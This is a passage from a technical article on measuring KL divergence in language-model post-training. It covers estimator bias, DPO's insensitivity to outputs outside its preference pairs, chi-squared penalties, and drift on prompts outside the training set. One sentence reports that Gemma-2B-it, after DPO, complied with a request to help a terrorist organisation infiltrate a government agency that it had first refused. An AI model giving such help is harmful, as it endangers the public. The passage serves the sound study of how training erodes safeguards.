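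The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a number puzzle, both with responses from much older versions of the policy. No arrangement gives an unbiased gradient in this case. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss at $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised training. These results are better evidence for a small penalty than Ivison's agent runs, though the tasks were far shorter.

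### The outputs a sample misses

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time a developer looks at it. Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense with a log-ratio of 200 nats, for example 40 tokens at 5 nats each. It adds

$$0.001 \times 200 = 0.2 \text{ nats}$$

to the true KL. A batch of 256 responses contains no nonsense with probability $0.999^{256} \approx 77\%$, and its estimate is then 0.2 nats too low. If the batch contains one such response, that response adds $200/256 \approx 0.78$ nats, about four times its proper share. The log shows a flat line with occasional small spikes, which look like ordinary noise.

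The size of a spike depends on the estimator. For the nonsense, $k_3$ gives 199, close to the log-ratio, but $k_2$ gives 20,000. $k_3$ is less reliable for responses that the policy has almost stopped producing. If there are only two possible responses, and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.1% while the reference model gives it 50%, the true KL is 0.69 nats. The 77% of batches that don't contain the rare response give 0.69 with $k_1$ but only 0.19 with $k_3$, so $k_3$ misses most of the drift in those batches despite its better reputation.

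Nonsense is even easier to miss when it occurs only on certain prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts produce nonsense in a tenth of their responses, and the rest produce none. A batch of 8 prompts with 32 responses each, the layout that Ivison's team found more stable, misses it 93% of the time. More responses per prompt hardly help, because most batches contain none of the affected prompts. Batches also never include prompts from outside the training set, so they can't reveal nonsense that occurs only there.

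Some training code also clips log-ratios, replacing any value outside the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ with the nearest limit. This keeps one extreme response from dominating an update. With $\tau = 20$, the nonsense adds 0.02 nats to the average instead of 0.2. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that sampling more responses does not remove this error.

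They propose choosing $\tau$ to balance that error against sampling noise. For $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each and an error probability of $\delta$, the rule clips a share of responses equal to

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right).$$

With 256 prompts, one response to each and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule clips the most extreme 37% of log-ratios. Reducing that share to one in a thousand would require a batch of about 35 million prompts. The rule comes from a worst-case bound on the error in the training objective, so it may suit a penalty, but it would almost entirely remove rare nonsense from a log. A developer who clips the penalty can still log the unclipped log-ratios.

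### Changes that a token average hides

Averaging over tokens further shrinks the nonsense response's contribution to the KL estimate. If the other 999 responses have 1,000 tokens each, the 200 nats add only 0.0002 nats per token.

Useful changes can be almost as hard to see. In the token-swapping experiment from *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team changed an average of 38 tokens in each Qwen2.5-32B response, under 4% of the total. This raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to above 25%, about the level of the SimpleRL model. Matching the stronger DAPO model took about 280 changed tokens per response, or 8%, and raised accuracy above 44%.

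If 38 changed tokens in a 1,000-token response each contributed 0.5 nats to the KL, the average over the response would be only 0.019 nats per token, even though accuracy had tripled. Harmful changes of the same size at 38 tokens would give the same average.

The altered tokens are also hard to spot by reading. The base model's tokens that undid the improvement when swapped in were mostly plausible in context. Even where predictions had changed substantially, more than 80% of the DAPO model's first choices were among the base model's top three. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end, although individual responses varied widely. Plotting KL by position therefore shows more than a single average.

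### Using the full next-token distribution

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using probabilities that $k_1$ throws away. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up the positions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

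The inner sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, not just the one the policy sampled. In the two-token example, the estimate is 0.193 every time. For longer responses, some noise remains because the openings $y_{<t}$ are still sampled. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and never noisier than $k_1$, and it can't be negative.

They tested it on GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews, where it had the lowest variance of the estimators they compared, while $k_3$ sometimes had extremely high variance. They also derived a matching gradient, and training with it gave more consistent results between runs and models that more often reached the highest reward at a given KL.

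Both models already calculate these distributions when they score a response, so the method needs no extra passes through the networks, but it can need far more memory. At two bytes per value and with GPT-2's vocabulary, the full distributions for a 4,000-token response take about 400 megabytes per model, compared with 8 kilobytes for the sampled tokens alone. For 256 responses, that is about 100 gigabytes per model. Developers can avoid storing it all by processing a few positions at a time. They can also work mainly with the most probable tokens, a compromise between bias and variance that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) studies.

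Using the full distribution at each position helps little with rare nonsense, however. Suppose the 40 tokens of nonsense begin with a token that the policy picks once in 1,000 responses. An ordinary response passes through the position where that token could have appeared, so the estimate includes the token's contribution of $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$ nats. The other 0.195 nats come from the 39 tokens that follow it, which the estimate misses if the batch contains no nonsense. Having a 95% chance of seeing the nonsense at least once takes about 3,000 responses, and measuring its frequency to within roughly 10% takes about 100,000, or 50 million tokens at 500 tokens per response.

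## Measuring on a fixed dataset instead of the model's own outputs

Estimating reverse KL requires responses sampled from the policy, but many post-training runs never generate any. In offline training, developers collect all the responses before the run begins. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a less compute-intensive alternative to RLHF. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

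### How DPO uses the reference model

DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, $x$, where a person or another model has chosen one response, $y^+$, and rejected the other, $y^-$. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability of choosing $y^+$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

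The optimal policy under a KL penalty satisfies $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward, with the policy it is training in place of $\pi^*$. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

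The DPO loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It uses the reference model only for its probabilities on these two responses, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy writes. If training multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, the DPO loss doesn't change. Halving both, for example, gives the same loss for that pair whether the freed probability goes to excellent responses or gibberish.

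### One output in ten that nobody wrote down

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains a single pair, in which A is chosen over B. C is nonsense and isn't in the dataset.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.500 | 0.450 | −0.105 |
| B (rejected) | 0.499 | 0.449 | −0.106 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.001 | 0.101 | 4.615 |

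A developer who checks the two responses in the dataset finds that both have lost about 0.105 nats, which looks like a mild change. The DPO loss is still at its starting value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, to four decimal places. But one output in ten is now nonsense, up from one in a thousand, and the true reverse KL is

$$0.450 \times (-0.105) + 0.449 \times (-0.106) + 0.101 \times 4.615 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

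The estimators from the previous section give wrong values for A and B. $k_1$ gives −0.105, but a KL divergence can't be negative. $k_3$ gives 0.006, which looks plausible but is about 65 times too small.

Comparing the full next-token distributions on the dataset's text would be better, because it would include the probability that moved to the word where C first differs from A and B. It would still miss any drift in the rest of C, which isn't in the dataset.

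The loss allows probability to move to C but doesn't push it there in particular, and on some datasets many policies fit equally well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues) gives the example of two annotators who disagree, so that the data contains both "A beats B" and "B beats A". If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, every policy that also gives them equal probabilities minimises the loss. One such policy gives each of them half, and another gives nearly all the probability to C.

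They also trained a small network on a toy version of the problem, with three example sequences for SFT and a single preference pair. DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair at all three values of $\beta$ they tried. Repeating the DPO run gave noticeably different results. They chose a single pair to make data extremely scarce, but real preference datasets also contain only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write.

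### Coverage

The question for offline training is how well the data covers the responses that the trained policy may give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two conditions. *Global coverage* requires a single number $C$ such that, for every possible policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

They assume the reference model generated the responses in the dataset, so the ratio measures how under-represented a response is in the data. *Local coverage* requires such a limit only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference model.

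They prove that without global coverage, DPO offers no guarantee at all. Their counterexample also has three responses, but the reference model never writes the third. They grant DPO a good fit to the data. The *implicit reward*, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ up to a constant, has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. One policy that meets this condition underrates both known responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Each then has $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the remainder:

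$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

An error of 0.01 in the reward puts 9.5% of the probability on the third response at $\beta = 0.1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.01$. The reverse KL is infinite in both cases because the reference model gives that response a probability of zero.

Language models give every string some probability, so their reverse KL stays finite, but $C$ becomes extremely large. A policy that always gives one response $y$ has a ratio of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ on that response, so $C$ must be at least as large as this ratio for the rarest response. For twenty tokens of gibberish with a probability of one in ten thousand each, the ratio is $10^{80}$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to the best policy under global coverage, but their bound on the shortfall is proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is too large to be useful when $C$ is $10^{80}$.

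RLHF needs only local coverage, because its penalty uses the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal RLHF policy has a reverse KL of at most $2R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 20 nats. This limit is real but loose, since a policy within it can still produce a lot of nonsense. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a modest KL can make some responses exponentially more likely than before, so they have to assume that the local coverage limit is reasonably small.

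The theorem shows that a disastrous policy can fit the data well, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. That depends on how the network generalizes from the responses in the data to all other responses.

### When the chosen response loses probability

Researchers first noticed this kind of carry-over because the chosen responses became less likely during DPO. The loss can still fall when this happens, as long as the probability of the rejected responses drops more. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *likelihood displacement* and gives two examples. In the first, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In the second, taken from Razin and colleagues (2025), Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency, but complied after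 DPO lowered the probability of its refusals.

The decline is not always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble its own outputs. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, in this case, the average fall in the responses' log-probability approximates the forward KL, which must rise if the policy changes at all. In the three-response example, the log-probabilities of the two responses in the data fell by about 0.105 nats, close to the forward KL of 0.101. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against the square root of this fall, quality first improved and then declined, much as it does when KL grows in RLHF.

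The probability that chosen responses lose may also move to better responses. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each with 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The preference pairs covered only 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best one, because the features allowed the model to generalize to good responses outside the pairs.

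The team then removed the features, so that nothing learned about one response applied to any other. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but without regard to their quality. A real language model lies somewhere between these two simulations. It generalises well to a paraphrase of a good answer and perhaps badly to text unlike anything in the pairs. A falling log-probability therefore shows that probability has moved, but a developer can find out where only by sampling from the policy.

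### Over-optimisation within a single pass

Rafailov and colleagues measured how quality changes during offline training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which each apply a different function to the same difference of log-ratios, and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

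For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL grew. With the wider KL budgets, quality peaked after only 25% of the data, then declined while KL kept rising. By that point the model had seen about 23,000 pairs, each only once, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the early peak. The formula that Gao's team fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted them about equally well.

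The smallest model drifted furthest at the same settings and showed over-optimisation almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO its quality showed little or no decline. The IPO loss is lowest at a fixed difference between the two log-ratios, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the decline.

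A DPO model's training loss had almost no relationship with its win rate, and neither did the share of training pairs in which its implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher. Both statistics are calculated from the dataset's responses, while the win rate depends on what the model itself writes.

Song and colleagues measured how far DPO moves a model on the same task. After one pass over the data, their Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters were 45 and 69 nats from the reference model. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the models had moved at least 0.8 and 1.3 nats per token. They drifted this far even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. In experiments by Sabbaghi's team on other tasks and models, helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token.

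### Estimating KL on fresh samples

The most direct remedy is to sample some responses from the policy during training and penalise the reverse KL on those. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds such a penalty to the DPO loss. The new responses don't need labels or scores, because the penalty uses only their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. HyPO uses the $k_1$ estimate as a fixed weight on each response's log-probability, which gives the correct gradient.

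In the three-response example, a batch of 256 fresh samples would contain about 26 copies of C, each with a log-ratio of 4.6, so the penalty would apply to the nonsense immediately. If C still had a probability of one in a thousand, most batches would contain no copies of it, a limitation that any sampled estimate has with rare responses.

On the Reddit task, HyPO cut the smaller Pythia model's reverse KL from 45 to 27 nats and raised its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. For the larger one, it cut the reverse KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO also prevented much of the extra drift when training ran for five passes. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

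These results support the diagnosis, since the added term uses no new preferences and changes only where training measures the drift. But at 49 nats, the HyPO model is still far from its reference. Its win rates also remained below those of PPO, which uses fresh samples for the reward as well as the drift. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the implicit reward in DPO.

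Chen and colleagues use fresh samples to control the size of each update. In the version they analyse mathematically, training rejects any update that would take the exact reverse KL above a limit. Nobody can calculate this KL for a large model, so their practical version averages the log-ratio per token over a batch of the policy's responses and takes smaller steps when the average is high. As they note, this average can be negative and the smaller steps don't enforce a limit, so the proof doesn't apply to the practical version.

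### Adding a likelihood term

Another remedy is to add an SFT loss to DPO. This loss rewards the policy for keeping the chosen responses likely or, in some versions, the reference model's own responses. It needs no sampling and directly counteracts the fall in these responses' probability.

But nonsense can become more common even when the chosen response doesn't lose probability. Suppose the trained model in the example instead gives A a probability of 0.501, B 0.398 and C 0.101. The chosen response has gained slightly, the rejected one has lost a fifth of its probability, and both the DPO loss and the SFT loss have improved. Yet C is exactly as common as in the original example, and the reverse KL is slightly higher, at 0.38 nats.

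A term that covers all the reference model's responses is stricter, because it amounts to a forward-KL penalty. It can prevent the model from departing completely from the data, but it does little to prevent occasional nonsense, because forward KL barely rises when the model starts producing some gibberish, as the first toy case showed.

Several groups proved in 2024 that DPO with an SFT term resists over-optimisation. Their proofs assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any blend of two policies is also available. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that real networks don't satisfy this assumption and prove that the guarantee fails without it.

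Experiments also suggest that the choice of pairs matters. Razin and co-workers found that removing pairs whose responses had very similar internal representations in the model could reduce likelihood displacement more than an SFT term did. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler filter, removing pairs whose responses had similar probabilities under the reference model. Used alone, this filter changed length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by less than 0.4 percentage points for four Mistral and Llama models.

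They then used the removed pairs in their own method, ComPO, which makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. It then moves the weights in the direction the successful changes share. This raised the adjusted win rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points over plain DPO, although one model's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Unlike DPO, ComPO checks the absolute probability of the chosen response, but the policy with 0.501, 0.398 and 0.101 would pass that check too.

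### The chi-squared penalty

The penalty that Huang and colleagues propose in place of KL relies mainly on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The trained model in the three-response table has a chi-squared divergence of 5.0 and a reverse KL of 0.37. If the reference model had written C once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence would be about 5,000, but the reverse KL would be only about 1.1.

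This steep rise matches how much less a developer can trust a reward learned from the data. Huang and colleagues show that when the policy replaces the reference model, the error in the learned reward grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$, up to a constant. This factor is 2.4 when C starts at one in a thousand and about 71 when it starts at one in a million.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which is equivalent to penalising the chi-squared divergence and the reverse KL together. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under this penalty can make a response at most 11 times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times. Nonsense that starts at one in a million outputs could therefore reach about 2% of outputs under the KL penalty, but only about one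 in 90,000 under the combined penalty.

One of the paper's examples compares DPO and χPO on misleading preference data. The reference model gives a safe response 50% of the time, a good one 5%, a bad one 5% and a useless one 40%. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The ten preference pairs contain neither the good response nor the bad one, and the learned reward ranks the bad response above the good one. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's solution gives the bad response 94% of the time and the safe one 6%, while χPO's gives the bad response 26% of the time and the safe one 72%. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, whereas χPO raises that of the safe one.

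In this small case, raising $\beta$ to 0.5 fixes DPO, and the trained model gives the bad response only 17% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no single $\beta$ works well for DPO across a family of more complex cases, because a value large enough to prevent over-optimisation also prevents useful learning.

They tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B, in experiments they call preliminary. The win rates below are averages over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

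| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the two methods are within each other's margin of error. χPO does better when training goes on longer or the penalty is weaker, and its advantage is very large at $\beta = 0.005$. Part of that advantage comes from χPO's penalty being stronger at the same $\beta$, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference model. Comparing the methods at equal KL would show how much the shape of the penalty adds.

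χPO also leaves the original gap open, because its loss still uses only the responses in the dataset. For the trained model in the three-response table, the χPO loss is almost unchanged from its starting value, just like the DPO loss. The guarantee excludes that policy by assuming that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every response, including those outside the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, C's implicit reward under χPO exceeds A's by 10.5, far outside the range for rewards between 0 and 1. Under DPO's formula the gap is only 0.47, so the same assumption would not exclude it. But the χPO loss can enforce the range only on responses it contains. A developer who wants to know whether the assumption holds has to look at fresh samples.

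### When fixed data is enough

A fixed dataset can give the correct reverse KL if it contains what the policy will say. A developer with responses from the reference model can weight each one by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which makes the average match what the policy would produce:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

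In the three-response example, each copy of C counts 101 times. A set of 10,000 responses would contain about ten copies, enough for a rough estimate. A set of 1,000 would miss C 37% of the time, and the estimated KL would then be about −0.09. If C's starting probability were one in a million, even 10,000 responses would almost certainly miss it.

Offline training is therefore safest when the model has only a few possible answers, as in classification, or when it stays so close to the reference model that hardly any of its outputs are new. Neither the data nor the reference model has to include every good sentence. In the simulation with 16 features, pairs from half of the responses were enough, because they covered every feature that affected quality. For open-ended text, nobody has a list of those features, so developers can't check in advance whether their data covers them.

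Data that covers a policy at first can also stop covering it as training goes on. The early peaks Rafailov and colleagues observed fit this explanation, since the pairs stayed the same while the models moved away from them. One response is iterative DPO, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. It alternates between collecting preferences on the current policy's responses and training on them. This restores coverage at each round, but it requires new labels and gives up much of the saving that made offline training attractive.

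Measuring drift on fresh samples takes far less compute than training on them. After a purely offline run, a developer can still generate responses from the finished model and calculate their log-ratios. In the three-response example, fifty responses from the model would include C at least once 99.5% of the time.

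## Drift on prompts outside the training set

Sampling fresh responses shows how far a policy has moved only on the prompts a developer samples from. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it averages over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

A prompt outside $\mathcal{D}$ adds nothing to this average, but training can still change the policy's responses to it because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. For example, training on mathematics problems also alters weights that the model uses to translate, refuse requests or make small talk.

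A hypothetical model either answers a prompt or refuses, and its log-odds of refusing start at −7. Training on mathematics problems raises one shared weight by 2. The network multiplies this weight by 1 for mathematics problems and by 5 for questions about the news, so the log-odds of refusing rise to −5 for mathematics problems and to 3 for news questions.

| Prompts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Reverse KL (nats) |
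|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in training) | 0.09% | 0.67% | 0.008 |
| News (not in training) | 0.09% | 95% | 6.5 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts less than 0.001 from the average reward, even though the model has almost stopped answering questions about the news. Adding a few news questions to the training set would hardly help, because if they made up 1% of the prompts, the average KL would be only 0.07 nats and the penalty 0.007.

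The multiplier for news questions could also have been zero, which would have left those answers unchanged. The penalty would be the same in either case, so developers have to measure drift on prompts outside the training set.

### InstructGPT's regressions

OpenAI encountered drift on prompts outside the training set when it trained InstructGPT from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training, which used SFT and then PPO with a KL penalty relative to the SFT model. Many of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions.

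People preferred the new models' responses, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation.

Raising the KL coefficient never fully restored scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it lowered the reward considerably. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the SFT model on customers' prompts, but it affects reading comprehension only through the shared weights.

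What worked better was to add ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining documents well. Maximising this term is the same as minimising the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy, by the identity for the SFT loss. The term therefore limits drift on a much wider range of text than customers' prompts.

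The mix greatly reduced the regressions but did not remove all of them. Raters liked the models about as much with it as without it, except that the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. With the mix, the smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the models trained without the mix were slightly more truthful than GPT-3.

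### Reasoning models on three kinds of prompt

InstructGPT's test scores show lost ability but don't measure how far the output distribution moved on each kind of prompt. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) measures this for three reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing each with the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It averages the $k_1$ estimate of reverse KL over prompts, using responses sampled from the reasoning model.

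The team used three families of prompts. The first contained questions about the news that required an exact answer. The second contained questions about whether someone's behaviour was "wrong" or "not wrong", sometimes after an instruction to ignore human morality. The third contained requests to continue an offensive text for about 150 words, under system prompts that were neutral, encouraged toxic language or forbade it. The figures below are for whole responses, presumably in nats, and the ranges show the variation across instructions.

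| Model | Compared with | News questions | Moral judgements | Offensive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Its base model | 13.4 | 8.6–9.5 | 16.9–23.4 |
| DeepScaleR (GRPO) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8.5 | 19.3–22.6 | 325–346 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (distillation) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.3 | 26.6–31.8 | 330–357 |
| s1.1 (SFT) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 294 | 410–430 | 465–474 |

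DeepScaleR's KL is about 41 times as high on offensive texts with a neutral system prompt as on news questions. A developer who checked only the news questions would conclude that DeepScaleR is closer to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is to its own base.

Longer responses explain part of this gap. Kini and colleagues note that, by the chain rule, a long chain of thought can make the total KL large even if the probabilities the model assigns to the final answer change little. Their tables give only totals, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from length. If DeepScaleR wrote 10 tokens for a news answer and 200 for a continuation, its KL would be 0.85 nats per token for the news answer and 1.7 for the continuation. Length would then account for a factor of 20 and the higher KL per token for the remaining factor of 2, but other lengths would divide the gap differently.

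The same assumption of a 10-token answer fails for s1.1, because 294 nats would then average 29 nats per token, which is implausibly high. The model almost certainly wrote much longer responses, so its high KL on every family may reflect their length as well as a larger change in each token.

The table also shows less about training methods than its labels suggest. DeepScaleR's developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Neither model descends from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so DeepScaleR's row mostly measures a difference that existed before its reinforcement learning began. That would explain why the two rows are so similar.

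Large KL often accompanied worse behaviour, but not always. The team averaged toxicity scores across several model sizes for each training method. With neutral system prompts, the average was 17.7% for the chat models, 41.9% for SFT models, 31.4% for GRPO models and 20.3% for distilled models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had a slightly higher KL than DeepScaleR on these prompts, yet distilled models were only slightly more toxic than the chat models. In moral judgements, SFT models had by far the highest KL and refused 82.7% of ordinary questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

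Kini and colleagues describe the KL results as a diagnostic and don't claim that drift caused the worse behaviour. The study shows that KL depends heavily on the prompts. However, they did not measure KL on the mathematics and coding problems used for training, so the study doesn't show how much the KL logged during training would have understated the drift on other prompts.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

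Other experiments suggest that developers can learn a lot from KL on the training task alone. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

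"RL's Razor" tested how much language models forgot when trained on new tasks, using six unrelated benchmarks that cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old performance as they improved on the new task. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

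The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradients all failed to do so consistently. The forward KL from the original model $\pi_0$, measured on prompts from the new task, did much better:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

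In a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, a figure Lambert also quotes. In the language-model experiments, the same kind of curve explained 71%. The team attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, although other factors could also matter in language models.

The researchers used the classifier because they could train it to convergence many times. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different labellings were equally accurate. Models trained by SFT on different arbitrary labellings forgot different amounts, but all the results fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence.

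The team also used the classifier for a stronger test of whether KL matters more than the algorithm. They calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original model, which preserves the relative probabilities that model gave to the correct labels. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning.

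Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Either difference could keep KL low. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four kinds of training, on-policy and offline, each with and without negative examples. Models trained with GRPO or with an on-policy method that ignores wrong answers moved less in KL and forgot less than models trained offline. This contradicts another group's explanation that learning from mistakes is what protects old abilities.

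On-policy training stays close to the original model because it can reinforce only responses that the model already gives. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, no matter how unlikely the original model was to produce them. Sullivan and Koller predicted from this difference that language would drift mainly on tasks new to the model.

On-policy training can even improve responses to unfamiliar prompts. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate from written descriptions using absolute directions and were then tested on relative ones. Accuracy per step on the relative directions was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

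### When both findings hold

Shenfeld's team asked whether KL on the new task ranks models by how much they forget, while Kini's team measured KL on particular kinds of prompt. A measure can rank every model correctly and still understate the drift on some prompts by a large factor. For example, if three models have moved 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats on the training task and 10, 20 and 40 nats on offensive texts, the training-task figures rank the models correctly but understate their drift on offensive texts by a factor of 100.

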